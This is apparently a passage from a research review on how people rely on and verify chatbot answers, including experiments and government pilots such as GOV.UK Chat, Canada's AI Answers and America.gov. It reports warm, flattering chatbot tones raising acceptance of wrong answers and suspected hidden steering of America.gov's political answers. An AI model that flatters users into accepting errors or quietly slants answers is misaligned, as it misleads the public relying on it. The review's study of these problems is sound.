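People are more careful when a chatbot expresses doubt. A warm tone may make them less careful, and operators often choose one because users like it. For *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each, three of which were right and three wrong. About half the participants saw the answers in a neutral style. The rest saw the same answers with emojis and emotional words, an opening "Amazing question!" and a closing offer to explore the topic further.

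People could question the chatbot, press a button for a Google search, or use anything else. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. On any one question, 62% to 64% of people opened at least one page. That is far more than in the click records from everyday use, as might be expected, because the search button sat under the answer, participants knew the extension was recording them, and many people dropped out when asked to install it.

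People did hardly any of this checking through the chatbot's own links, which accounted for about 1% of the ordinary web pages they opened. Recording only clicks on citations would have made it seem that almost nobody checked.

Most people checked either every answer or none. Of the 199 people, 82 looked something up on ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 for none and 54 for some. Yet when the researchers asked how they had decided, 115 described checking only under certain conditions. Some of those 115 may have meant that they consulted other chatbots for only some questions, but many people seem to think they are more selective than they are. People were also no more likely to open a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

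The friendly tone made participants more likely to accept the chatbot's answers. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical participant accepted about 35% of wrong answers from the neutral chatbot and 53% from the warm one. For right answers, the figures were about 75% and 85%. Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers because only that effect was statistically significant. But measured as odds, the two effects are nearly the same size, and the one on right answers narrowly missed significance. The simplest reading is that warmth made people more willing to accept answers in general, whether right or wrong. The size of the effect on wrong answers is very uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from a slight increase in the odds of acceptance to an almost fourfold one.

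Warmth did not change how often people checked, and only seven people mentioned it when explaining their choices. It may have mattered most when sources disagreed and people had to pick one. A warm style could also make the answers worse, but this experiment did not test that because it kept the content the same. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2026 article in Nature reporting that training language models to be warm can reduce their accuracy.

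Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open an ordinary website, and more likely to accept answers whether they were right or wrong. Pyae's survey, described earlier, found no correlation between trust and what people said about their checking. Yazan and colleagues' result deserves more weight because they recorded what people did.

The researchers measured chatbot literacy by asking how familiar people were with seven terms, such as "token" and "hallucination". People with higher scores checked no more often than others, but they were more likely to find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, and did about as well when it was right. They may have been better at judging what they found. Lessons may not give other people the same skill. A 2025 trial by Puppart and Aru found that a short course in AI literacy did not reduce over-reliance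 on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

Surprisingly, people who consulted another AI were more accurate, while people who searched the web were not. Yazan and colleagues suggest that checking with a second AI could be a good strategy because it can combine many sources quickly, but their data give two reasons for caution. First, people who generally used other AI tools did better overall, but individuals did no better on the questions where they used those tools more. This suggests a difference between the people rather than a benefit from checking. Second, the gain appeared mainly when the first chatbot was right. When it was wrong, which is when a check matters most, the improvement was small and could be due to chance.

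The poor result for web search has a lot to do with the questions, most of which the researchers wrote to exploit conflicts between sources. They used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question asked which South American country comes second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. The right answer was Colombia, but the chatbot's answer was Venezuela, and anyone who checked Wikipedia would have found Venezuela ranked higher there too. A search for a tax deadline is more likely to lead to an official page that gives the correct date.

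The questions were also trivia, and participants were paid 10p for each question on top of an hourly rate, so people who checked none of these answers might well check an answer about their own visa.

Checking every answer or none also makes some sense when all the answers look equally certain, as these did. In the 2024 medical experiment, people searched more often when the AI expressed doubt. Some people may never check because they have never seen a chatbot express doubt.

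## Experiments with public-service and health tasks

Most of the experiments described so far used questions that contained every fact the chatbot needed and had the same answer for everyone. A tenant facing a rent rise must also decide which facts to mention and work out which part of the answer applies to their tenancy. In experiments with tasks like this, people often do far worse than the chatbot they are using.

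### Rent and child health on government pages

In November 2023 the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British company that began as a government unit, asked 5,019 adults in the UK to solve two problems using government web pages. In one, a landlord had announced a 35% rent increase three months into a one-year tenancy. The other involved recognising constipation in a child. Participants answered three multiple-choice questions on each problem, for a score out of six.

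BIT's *AI chatbots in public services* (2023) describes five versions of the pages, which the researchers assigned at random. A control group of 1,090 people saw the pages alone. The other four groups also had a chatbot, which used an OpenAI model instructed to answer from the page. Two of the chatbot designs sat in a corner of the screen and expanded after 15 seconds if the person ignored them. The other two filled the top of the page, and one began with a message about how it worked and the limits of AI advice.

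The groups with a chatbot scored slightly lower than the control group. However, only 40% of the people who saw a chatbot sent it a message, and they scored higher than those who didn't.

BIT randomised only the first comparison, by assigning who saw a chatbot, so those groups should have been alike in other ways. People chose for themselves whether to use the chatbot, and BIT acknowledges that those who did may have been more engaged from the start.

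An invented example shows how a chatbot could lower everyone's score and still look helpful. Suppose half the participants are careful and would score 5 from the page alone, and half are in a hurry and would score 3, for an average of 4. The chatbot lowers everyone's score by 0.2 points, so the average falls to 3.8. If 60% of the careful people use it but only 20% of the hurried ones, users average 4.3 and non-users about 3.5. The users' average is also higher than the control group's average of 4.

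BIT reviewed the conversations and found no inaccurate information from the chatbot. It thinks the chatbot distracted people from a short, clear page that already contained the answers. If the chatbot's answers were accurate, the trial didn't measure over-reliance, because there were no wrong answers to accept. It does show that accurate answers don't guarantee better-informed users. People may not notice the difference either, since 64% to 69% of those with a chatbot said the task was not challenging, compared with 62% of the control group. BIT expected chatbots to help more with harder tasks, such as interpreting the tax code or finding information across the whole of GOV.UK.

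The trial also asked people whether AI is trustworthy. In the control group, 46% agreed, compared with 53% and 56% for the two corner designs and 59% for both whole-page designs. The message about AI's limits therefore made no visible difference. BIT's article on the trial gives different figures, 63% with a chatbot and 56% without, but the difference is in the same direction.

This result is weaker evidence against warnings than it looks, because the question was about AI in general, and a person can view AI more favourably and still doubt a particular answer. With the message, 89% of people trusted the information in their task, compared with 90% for the same design without it. Like the other tests of warnings, the trial suggests that a general notice changes little, but it can't show whether the notice would have helped anyone reject a wrong answer.

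### Medical scenarios

In a study led by the University of Oxford, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK a more difficult task. Participants read short medical scenarios and decided which conditions might explain the symptoms and what to do next, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever method they would normally use at home.

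According to Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, large language models identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios when tested alone, but people using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases. The models chose the right level of care about 56% of the time alone, while people using them did so less than 45% of the time. People with a chatbot did no better than people without one on either measure.

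*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) attributes the fall in accuracy largely to people giving the chatbot incomplete or misrepresented information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues sampled, the person's first message contained only some of the relevant details, which partly supports this explanation. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in similar terms, but the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care.

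The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations or slightly more, about twice as often as people named one in their final answers. So at least half of the fall from 94.9% came after the chatbot had suggested a relevant condition. The chatbots typically suggested more than one condition, and people without medical training had to choose between them.

This failure doesn't fit neatly into the first section's table, which sorts cases by whether the answer is right and whether the user accepts it. A reply that lists three conditions, one of them correct, is useful only to someone who can tell which matches their symptoms. A person who picks a wrong one has both relied on the chatbot and ignored its correct suggestion.

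The participants were also acting out someone else's illness from a scenario they could reread, whereas a real patient has to notice and describe their own symptoms. But a real patient can answer follow-up questions that the scenario didn't cover, and has more reason to read the reply carefully. The gap could therefore be larger or smaller in real use.

### Whether newer models ask for what is missing

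GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models might be better at drawing out the facts. Hua and colleagues tested this in July 2026 by sending scripted messages from four imaginary patients to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One patient first wrote only that they were throwing up and might have food poisoning. Later messages revealed that they had diabetes, had skipped their insulin and were breathing abnormally, which together can indicate a life-threatening emergency.

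All three models replied to the first message with advice for home care and a list of danger signs. None asked about long-term illness or regular medication. Across the four patients and three models, 9 of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. The other three were replies to a patient who began with chest pain. In those, the models gave warnings and asked questions first, perhaps because chest pain closely matched their safety training.

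When the researchers added an instruction to ask questions before giving advice, the models stopped giving early home-care advice in all 12 cases. But only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication in its first reply, which shows that a model can ask several sensible questions and still miss the most important one. Four scripts, each run once per model, are too few to estimate a failure rate. The scripts also supplied the important facts whether or not the model asked for them.

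Failure rates from larger tests can also rest on few cases. Hua and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, responded to more than half of emergencies by advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) traces that figure to 33 failures in 64 attempts, based on four patient descriptions with 16 variants each. It also retested models on the evaluation's original cases and found that question format affected the measured failures.

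The largest trial with real patients gives better evidence that it helps when chatbots ask questions. Breda and colleagues, most of them at Google, randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to one of five symptom chatbots. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information, mostly through follow-up questions, and were on average about 28% more accurate. The researchers counted a chatbot as accurate if its five most likely diagnoses included the one the user later reported getting from a clinician.

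That result concerns only the information people give the chatbot, not whether they understood the list of five diagnoses or chose sensibly from it. The user-led version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now an old model, so the benefit could be smaller with models that ask more questions by default.

People seem willing to answer a chatbot's questions about context. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies with 163 people in total. Participants valued a chatbot that asked for context, even when this delayed the answer by several turns, and rated it more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one. In some earlier experiments, by contrast, the extra steps frustrated people.

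In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), 6 of 15 participants worried that their first message might omit key information. Four of the five participants over 65 organised their descriptions the way their doctors did, using old clinical notes as a guide. People with a new problem have no such notes, and they can worry about omitting something without knowing what it is.

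None of these newer tests repeats the Oxford comparison, because none measures what people decide after reading the answers. Current models may have narrowed the gap considerably.

### Caseworkers with right and wrong suggestions

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 nonprofit caseworkers in Los Angeles on the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps Americans on low incomes buy food. The caseworkers help people apply for benefits, so they should be better than most of the public at spotting a wrong answer. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules. A randomly chosen 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question.

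The researchers generated the suggestions in advance with language models, had experts check them, and then controlled how many wrong ones each person saw. The simulated chatbots' accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%. Caseworkers got 49% of the questions right on their own, 57% with the least accurate chatbots (53% to 73% accurate), and 76% with the most accurate (at least 96%).

Gosciak and colleagues separated the effects of right and wrong suggestions by comparing results on the 35 questions for which they had a plausible wrong suggestion. The table shows how often caseworkers answered correctly. The difficulty labels are based on how well the caseworkers without a chatbot did.

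| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

Wrong suggestions halved the caseworkers' accuracy overall. On the easy questions, accuracy fell from 75% without suggestions to 30% with wrong ones, so most of the people who would have known the answer gave a wrong one. This meets even the strict definition of over-reliance described earlier, which counts only people who would otherwise have been right.

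Correct suggestions raised caseworkers' accuracy from 38% to 73%. Following every correct suggestion would have raised it to 100%, so they gained 35 of a possible 62 percentage points, or about 56%. On the hard questions, where they had the most to gain, they achieved about 58% of the possible improvement.

These figures explain why a better chatbot improves its users' answers by less than its own. If a is the share of suggestions that are right, r is how often people answer correctly after a right suggestion, and w is how often they do so after a wrong one, then:

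user's accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × w

For the 35 questions, r is 0.73 and w is 0.19, so each extra percentage point of chatbot accuracy adds about 0.54 points to the caseworkers' accuracy. Even with a perfect chatbot, they would be right only 73% of the time. For a member of the public, a should be the chatbot's accuracy on the question as that person typed it. The Oxford study suggests this can be far lower than its accuracy on a complete description.

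By the same formula, a chatbot would improve caseworkers' answers if it were right more than about 17% of the time on the hard questions and about 81% on the easy ones, where caseworkers already knew more of the answers. The second figure is rough because it rests on four questions. A real chatbot would probably also be more accurate on easy questions than on hard ones.

Gosciak and colleagues conclude that failing to use correct suggestions is a much larger problem than following wrong ones, and they are right by number of answers. If a chatbot were right on 85 of 100 questions like these, caseworkers would still get about 23 of those 85 wrong. The 15 wrong suggestions would lead to errors on only about 3 questions that caseworkers would otherwise have answered correctly.

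Counting answers misses part of the harm from wrong suggestions. The researchers asked caseworkers not to use outside tools, so those who didn't know an answer could only guess. If they would have guessed wrongly anyway, a wrong suggestion made no difference to their score. In an office, they might look up the rule or ask a colleague, and a confident wrong suggestion could stop them from doing so.

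Caseworkers could hardly tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and agreement did not differ significantly between better and worse chatbots. Those who had agreed more often before were more likely to agree again, which suggests a general habit of agreeing or disagreeing. Similarly, Yazan and colleagues found that most people checked either every answer or none.

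The researchers attribute the unused suggestions to a lack of trust, but inattention could explain some of them. About 37% of the caseworkers failed a test of whether they were reading instructions closely, and someone who skims a suggestion may not follow it even if they don't distrust it. Evidence of the chatbot's accuracy might help if the cause is distrust, but a shorter answer might do more if it is inattention.

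Indian community health workers, known as ASHAs, were somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) found that, in cases with little ambiguity, they followed 84.7% of a chatbot's correct answers but also 58.7% of its incorrect ones. More experienced and educated workers appeared less likely to follow incorrect advice.

The caseworker experiment probably shows chatbots at their best, because experts chose the most helpful version of each correct suggestion and nobody had to write a question. The real chatbot that inspired the study, from the company Nava, scored 85% on 89 of the multiple-choice questions but 76% when the researchers removed the options. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes the trial's result as a 40% improvement in accuracy, which is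 the relative increase from 49% to about 70%. In their separate 14-week pilot, about 65% of caseworkers with access used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 prompts each, and use declined over time.

### Which mistakes a source can correct

When a chatbot misstates a rule, as in Moffatt's case, users can find the correct rule in the source. In an example from Gosciak and colleagues, a chatbot may say that a client needn't report a cash gift from a relative, although SNAP counts the gift as income.

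Checking sources helps less when a rule has conditions. In another of their questions, a client wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment from the income that SNAP counts. Clients aged 60 or over can do this, but younger clients can't unless they are legally disabled. A chatbot might describe the deduction correctly and link to the right page, but a 45-year-old with a bad back would still have to decide whether they count as "disabled". Reading the official page won't help them decide unless it explains who qualifies as disabled.

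The experiment suggests that matching rules to circumstances is difficult even with all the facts. Caseworkers saw each client's age and disability status on the screen, but they did worse on questions where such details changed the answer, whether or not they were shown a suggestion. People asking for themselves may also stop reading before they reach the condition, a risk LITRG identified in GOV.UK Chat's winter fuel answer.

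A source may support a wrong answer when the user has left out a fact. Under the rules in England at the time of BIT's trial, a landlord normally needed the tenant's agreement to raise the rent during a fixed term, but could raise it on a rolling monthly tenancy with a month's notice. If a tenant didn't mention the fixed term, a chatbot could give the rule for rolling tenancies and cite a page that fully supported it. The tenant would notice the problem only if the page distinguished the two kinds of tenancy and they knew which one they had.

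The vomiting patient faces the same difficulty with more at stake. A page about food poisoning would support the advice to rest and sip fluids. If the page also warned people with diabetes to get help, the patient could recognize the danger, but only by reading that far and connecting the warning with a missed injection. When a chatbot lists several possible conditions, checking sources may not help the person choose between them, because each condition can have its own accurate page.

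Asking users a question before answering is likely to help more with these failures than adding a link afterward. The chatbot could ask the tenant whether their contract has an end date, and the SNAP client whether they receive a disability benefit. This should be easier for benefits than for medicine, since the eligibility rules already list the facts that change the answer. The service would still need to ask in words people understand and apply the reply correctly.

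The Centre for Homelessness Impact, a British organisation, is running a randomised trial of its housing chatbot, which assesses a person's situation, offers tailored advice and drafts letters to landlords or the council. The trial tests whether the chatbot reduces the number of people to whom councils owe legal duties because they are homeless or at risk of it. That outcome would reflect facts people left out and advice they misunderstood, as well as any errors in the chatbot's answers.

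## What government pilots found about trust and checking

Governments have tested their own chatbots on thousands of people with real questions about tax, benefits and visas, so these pilots are more realistic than most of the experiments above. The British and Canadian teams reported how accurate the answers were and how much people liked them, but not how often people opened the sources or acted on wrong answers. Their reports therefore contain little direct evidence about over-reliance.

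### GOV.UK Chat and the GOV.UK name

Before its 2023 pilot, the Government Digital Service ran several rounds of internal testing, in which colleagues from across government tried to make the chatbot misbehave. About a dozen users then tried it, and the service later invited 1,000 people. It found that some of them underestimated or dismissed the risk of error because of the "credibility and duty of care" they associated with GOV.UK. It didn't report how many, so the finding doesn't show how common this reaction is.

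The following year, the Government Digital Service's *How we’re designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) described three misconceptions found in its research:

- Answers would be wrong only if users made mistakes in their questions.
- Answers could not be wrong, because the information came from GOV.UK.
- Users would be able to spot any inaccuracies themselves.

The first belief is partly true, since a question that leaves out a fact often gets the wrong rule. But it falsely reassures people who word their questions carefully. The second assumes that an accurate page guarantees an accurate answer, but a language model can leave out an exception that the page includes. The third may be the hardest to correct, because a person can hold it while accepting that the chatbot makes mistakes. It is probably wrong for most people. In *When Should I Trust This?*, described earlier, people rated right answers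 only slightly higher than wrong ones.

The screen design contributed to this confidence. When the team tested different versions, users took GOV.UK's crown logo as a sign that the tool was trustworthy. The team made the chatbot look different from the rest of the site to protect the GOV.UK brand and show that the product was still on trial. It had an avatar, animations, an emoji in the welcome message and the label "experimental". The team did not report whether the new look made anyone more cautious.

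### The links and the opening messages

The source links began as a tool for developers to see which pages the system had selected as relevant. In tests, users followed the links when they wanted more detail or reassurance, so the team turned them into a feature called "check this answer". It links to the pages the system used to write the answer, and the team expected any "major differences" between the answer and those pages to be clear. That expectation is reasonable when the answer misstates a rule on a linked page, but not when it leaves out an exception that appears on another page.

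The links also help people get to a form or further reading, so someone who clicks one may not be checking the answer. The team found that the linked pages served as a "marker of credibility and trustworthiness". This fits the experiments in which links raised trust even though few people opened them.

The team had more trouble with its warnings. It first tried a short notice on the start page, then a separate page headed "before you start", but neither worked well enough. It replaced them with timed messages in the chat, so that users could read each one before the next appeared. In these messages, the team explained hallucination and warned that the chatbot could present incorrect information confidently. Users also had to choose between "I understand" and "tell me more".

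In the messages, the team described these risks as limits of all generative AI so that users would not think they were specific to GOV.UK Chat. This is accurate, but it may not correct the second misconception, because someone who believes that official content protects GOV.UK Chat from error can agree that AI makes mistakes in general and still not apply the warning to this chatbot.

After these changes, just under 80% of research participants understood that GOV.UK Chat could contain inaccurate information. The rest did not, despite messages designed to explain the risk. The Government Digital Service said the share who understood was much higher than in earlier tests, but it had worded the question slightly differently then, which may explain part of the rise. It did not give the earlier figure or the number of participants.

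Sam Dub, the lead product manager, wrote in 2026 that the team had cut the introduction in the GOV.UK app version to three messages, on the chatbot's purpose, the need to double-check answers and the use of conversation data. People may read more of a shorter introduction, or they may miss the explanation of why a confident answer can be wrong. The 80% figure came from the longer version, so it doesn't show which effect the shorter one has.

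### The later pilots and the launch

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports on two further pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the app over four weeks.

Accuracy rose from 76% in the unit's earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. Subject experts and automated tools scored the answers, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met all of GOV.UK's content standards. This strict rule suits public information because it counts omissions as errors. Many of the inaccurate answers covered only part of the question, but the unit did not publish how many were false and how many were incomplete, so readers can't tell from the 10% error rate how often an answer could have caused a loss.

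During the web pilot, the chatbot gave some people no answer because it couldn't confidently answer their question as worded. The team then let it ask clarifying questions, and it now answers 88% of questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy applies to those answers, about 79 of every 100 such questions get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none. People who get an inaccurate answer may not realize that they need to look elsewhere, unlike those who get none.

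In the app pilot's survey, 73% of respondents found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. These figures probably come from only 45 people, since the unit analysed 45 survey responses for the app study, and 33 and 29 out of 45 round to those percentages. With a sample that small, satisfaction among similar users could plausibly be between 50% and 78%. Respondents were also only 7% of those with access, and may not have been typical.

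The unit's accounts of the pilots, the design and the launch give no figure for the share of users who opened a link, although it collected plenty of data that could have included this. For the web pilot alone, it analysed 4,764 user journeys, ran 99 usability tests and asked 15 people to keep diaries for a week. It reports that users appreciated the features that make answers easy to check. It also published the average response time (10.7 seconds) and the number of attempts to trick the chatbot into giving harmful or inappropriate answers (508, all of which failed).

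The chatbot became available to app users in March 2026. By the formal launch in May, the Government Digital Service was seeing the same performance as in the app pilot. At that level, up to about 1,300 of the answers to the first 15,000 questions would have been inaccurate, or fewer if many of the questions were out of scope. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group's test in May, described earlier, found some of the same kinds of error in answers about tax.

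Early users may also differ from later ones. The app had 563,000 registered users in the week after the launch, and they have to opt in to the chatbot (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*). The 7,800 people who had tried it by the launch were about 1.4% of registered users, and were perhaps keener on new technology than most.

The government wants far more people to use the chatbot, and the Government Digital Service planned to start testing ways to offer it on the GOV.UK website later in 2026. Some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) cites internal research suggesting that the chatbot could answer up to half of routine enquiries. If it replaced even 10,000 calls a day at its present accuracy, it would give about 1,000 inaccurate answers a day. The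 pilots did not measure how often call-centre staff are wrong, so it is unclear whether this would be worse for the public.

### Canada's AI Answers

AI Answers has a similar purpose to GOV.UK Chat but gives shorter answers with fewer links. It searches Canadian government websites and downloads pages when someone asks a question, because the pages change often. The Canada.ca Experience Office, which develops the service, gives an example in which a person gets tax refunds by direct deposit but still receives old-age pension payments by cheque. The service's answer is that the two programs do not automatically share bank details, so the person has to sign up separately for direct deposit of the pension.

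The notice "AI can make mistakes, always check your answer" appears below the answer, followed by the heading "Check your answer and take the next step" and a link to a page about direct deposit. As with GOV.UK Chat, users follow the same link whether they want to check the answer or take the next step.

The product manager, Gil Côté, explained the design in *The AI Answers Solution, by Employment and Social Development Canada* (2026), a talk published by the Canada School of Public Service. Answers should be about four sentences long. They come with one citation because a list can leave people unsure which page to trust. One link is easier to follow than five, but it can't take a reader to both a rule on one page and its exception on another.

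The service also limits each conversation to three questions, because AI systems tend to drift as a conversation goes on. In the service's third trial, answers to follow-up questions were 2% more likely to contain errors. The difference is small, but the limit kept conversations too short for much drift to appear. The limit may also get in the way of clarifying questions. When Côté demonstrated the service, he wrote that he was having trouble signing in to his account, and it asked for details before answering. If a reply like that counts as one of the three questions, a user who has to clarify once has only one left.

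The three trials handled 7,851 questions in total.

| | June–July 2025 | October–November 2025 | December 2025–January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,763 | 2,866 | 3,222 |
| Pages inviting people to try it | 2 | 12 | 112 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 95% | 96.7% |
| Positive feedback from users | 88% | 77% | 65% |

The rise in accuracy from 94% to 96.7% is uncertain. Government staff scored only a sample of answers in each trial, and the Experience Office describes the first sample both as 800 questions and as 13% of the trial, which would be about 230. Chance could easily explain the rise if the sample was 230 questions, but is unlikely to if it was 800. The mix of topics also changed between trials, and an automated system produced 174 of the 1,155 scores in the third.

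The Canadian scores can't be compared with GOV.UK Chat's 90% either, because the British rule requires an accurate answer to meet every standard for published content. In the second Canadian trial, 95% of the answers were accurate, but only 80.5% were "golden", meaning fully correct and useful. About 14 answers in 100 therefore contained no counted error but fell short in some way, and some of those would probably have counted as inaccurate under the British rule.

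The most common criticism in the third trial was that citations led to general topic pages instead of the specific page people needed. This criticism seems to have come from the departmental staff who evaluated the answers, since they had the rules in front of them. A general page makes checking slower and more likely to fail, because the user still has to find the right page. Someone in a hurry may see that the topic matches and stop checking.

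Some of the official pages contained errors. While evaluating answers, the department responsible for employment benefits found a page with outdated information about how to submit forms. A user who checked an answer against that page would have seen the wrong instructions confirmed. This finding is useful because departments can correct the pages for every reader, including people who never use the chatbot.

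Checking may be hardest for people who use neither English nor French. In the first trial, 8.4% of questions came in 19 other languages. AI Answers translates such a question into English, finds an answer and translates the answer back into the original language. But the federal pages it cites are normally in English and French, so a person who asks in Arabic may not be able to read the source.

Earlier sections suggested that chatbots ask for missing facts when a question is incomplete. In the trials, however, some users apparently didn't scroll down far enough to answer the clarifying question. The team added a sign that there was more to read, but did not report how many people replied afterwards.

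The Experience Office published click rates for the invitations to try the service, but not for the link under each answer. The missing rate is the one that matters for checking. On the government's contact page, 2.0% of visits led to a click on a banner at the bottom of the screen and 0.8% to a click on one at the top. On the health pages, the rate was 0.03% to 0.04%. The people in the trials were therefore a small, self-selected group.

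### Trust in a government chatbot

In July 2024, before the first trial of AI Answers, Canada's Digital Transformation Office asked visitors to Canada.ca which AI tools they would trust. It invited 3% of visitors, and 1,513 Canadians took part. They saw pictures of three tools responding to a question about a delayed passport. Of these participants, 47% trusted a chatbot made for Canada.ca the most, 20% chose Google's, 10% chose Microsoft's, and 23% trusted all three equally. This is a clear preference for the Canada.ca chatbot, although the office incorrectly calls 47% a majority.

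It is less clear that the government name caused it. In its picture, the Canada.ca chatbot asked when the person had applied and then gave a link to check the application's status, while the other two chatbots gave general information. Some people may have preferred the more helpful reply. Others did consider the name, commenting that a government tool would have the most up-to-date information. That belief is close to the British misconception that an answer based on GOV.UK content can't be wrong.

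The survey also tested "citations", which were labels disclosing that AI had produced a text or image, with no link to a source. When people compared text with and without a label, 68% trusted the labelled version more. This may not mean that disclosing the use of AI builds trust, because people saw the label they had already picked as their favourite, and one of the labels also stated that experts had reviewed the text for accuracy, which many respondents liked. AI Answers can't truthfully carry that label, because no expert reads its answers before users do.

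Canada.ca's *Reference checklist for AI help applications* tells departments to provide "highly visible" citation links for answers, label the tools clearly as AI, avoid human names and the word "chat", and test for accuracy. The experiments on citations suggest that more visible links will do little to reduce over-reliance unless many more people open them.

According to Canada.ca, a consistent appearance helps people recognise a trustworthy service. The British team made its chatbot look different from GOV.UK, partly to show that it was experimental. Canada's approach makes sense for helping people spot fake government websites, but it may also encourage them to trust the chatbot as much as the ordinary pages. Neither government has reported testing whether its approach changes how often people accept a wrong answer.

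The Canadian guidance defines success by how many people report that the tool solved their problem and how accurate experts judge it to be. This is better than counting users, but people can't report a wrong answer they haven't noticed.

### America.gov

The White House launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 as a single entry point to federal services. Its National Design Studio built the site, and the General Services Administration runs it. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that the chatbot uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, draws on about 29,000 government websites and links to the official pages behind each answer. People can also upload PDFs and ask questions by voice. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that the site will offer only information until 2027, when it is due to support applications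 and renewals.

America.gov promises "simple answers only from official government sources". Launch reports mention no general warning that answers may be wrong and no accuracy score from the government. One answer, on whether Donald Trump could run for president in 2028, did end with a note that it was not legal advice.

Outside testing began at once. Céline Gounder, a doctor and medical correspondent for CBS News, asked the chatbot 37 questions on subjects such as autism and vaccines. She reports some right answers and some wrong ones in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. Her questions covered disputed areas of health, so the results can't show how accurate the chatbot is on passports or pensions.

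Most of the early attention went to politics. On the first day, the Associated Press asked the chatbot about fraud in the 2020 election, and it answered that official sources showed none that changed the outcome, contradicting Trump. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that the site began to decline "political questions", including whether Trump had been impeached, while he was still speaking at the launch. Its headline attributes the change to the White House, but *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026), a report from the news agency AFP, states that it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. On 30 September the chatbot still rejected Trump's claim about record inflation under Joe Biden.

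The change affected answers unevenly. At about 9:15 that morning, an Axios reporter asked who had won in 2020 and got a refusal, while a colleague in Arkansas got the answer that Biden had won. By the time *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) appeared that afternoon, the reporter was again getting answers like those from the launch.

This could have innocent explanations. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Axios that such questions may be on the borderline of what the model classifies as political, so the result can vary by chance. Gemini and Grok may also handle them differently, and the site may reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an AI evaluation foundation, agreed that chance could be responsible but said hidden instructions might also be steering answers towards the president's views. The General Services Administration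 did not immediately respond to a request for information about those instructions.

About a week later, Schrader (2026) reported in *Trump's A.I. chatbot rewrites arts agencies' words* that the chatbot had recast wording from the National Endowment for the Arts, a federal agency, as "Super Intelligence". The chatbot also left out the administration's pressure on the Smithsonian museums. This is closer to the problem of whether citations support an answer, because an answer can link to an agency's page while using words the agency did not use.

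### What an official source guarantees

Even when a chatbot links to an official page, its answer may not match the page, and the next person may get a different answer. An operator can change a chatbot's instructions for everyone at once, and users normally can't see the change.

Some central control is necessary. When Canada announced its 2025 budget, the AI Answers team added special instructions within the hour, and the Experience Office reports that all the public's questions about the announcement got clear, accurate answers. An operator also needs this power to correct a wrong deadline quickly. But the same power would let an operator remove an awkward fact or stop answering questions about an unpopular benefit. There is no evidence that America.gov has done this with benefits, and its refusals to answer questions about the 2020 election would not cause anyone to lose a payment.

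A user can detect some kinds of alteration by opening the source, which will show the agency's original words if the answer replaced them. But there may be no source to open if the system refuses to answer or leaves out a page that would have changed the answer.

How strongly a matching official page supports a chatbot's answer also depends on the question. The agency that runs a passport service decides how people apply for a passport, so its page is usually the best place to check. But an official page can be wrong about a question of fact, such as whether a vaccine works. Gounder points out that America.gov's health answers cite agencies run by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who has long criticised vaccines. The answer and its source may agree there because the same officials control both.

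Outsiders can compare archived copies of an ordinary web page to see what changed and when. Chatbot answers vary too much for a single comparison to show that the chatbot has changed. If a chatbot randomly refused a question half the time, someone who asked once a day would see an answer one day and a refusal the next a quarter of the time, even if nobody had changed the chatbot. Twenty answers one day and twenty refusals the next would be very hard to explain by chance, provided the tester spaced the questions out enough to avoid stored answers. Operators could make this testing unnecessary by publishing the chatbot's instructions with a dated log of changes. Personal records would also help. For example, AI Answers shows an identification code with each conversation, which could help a user prove what answer they got.

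### Why the published figures don't measure reliance

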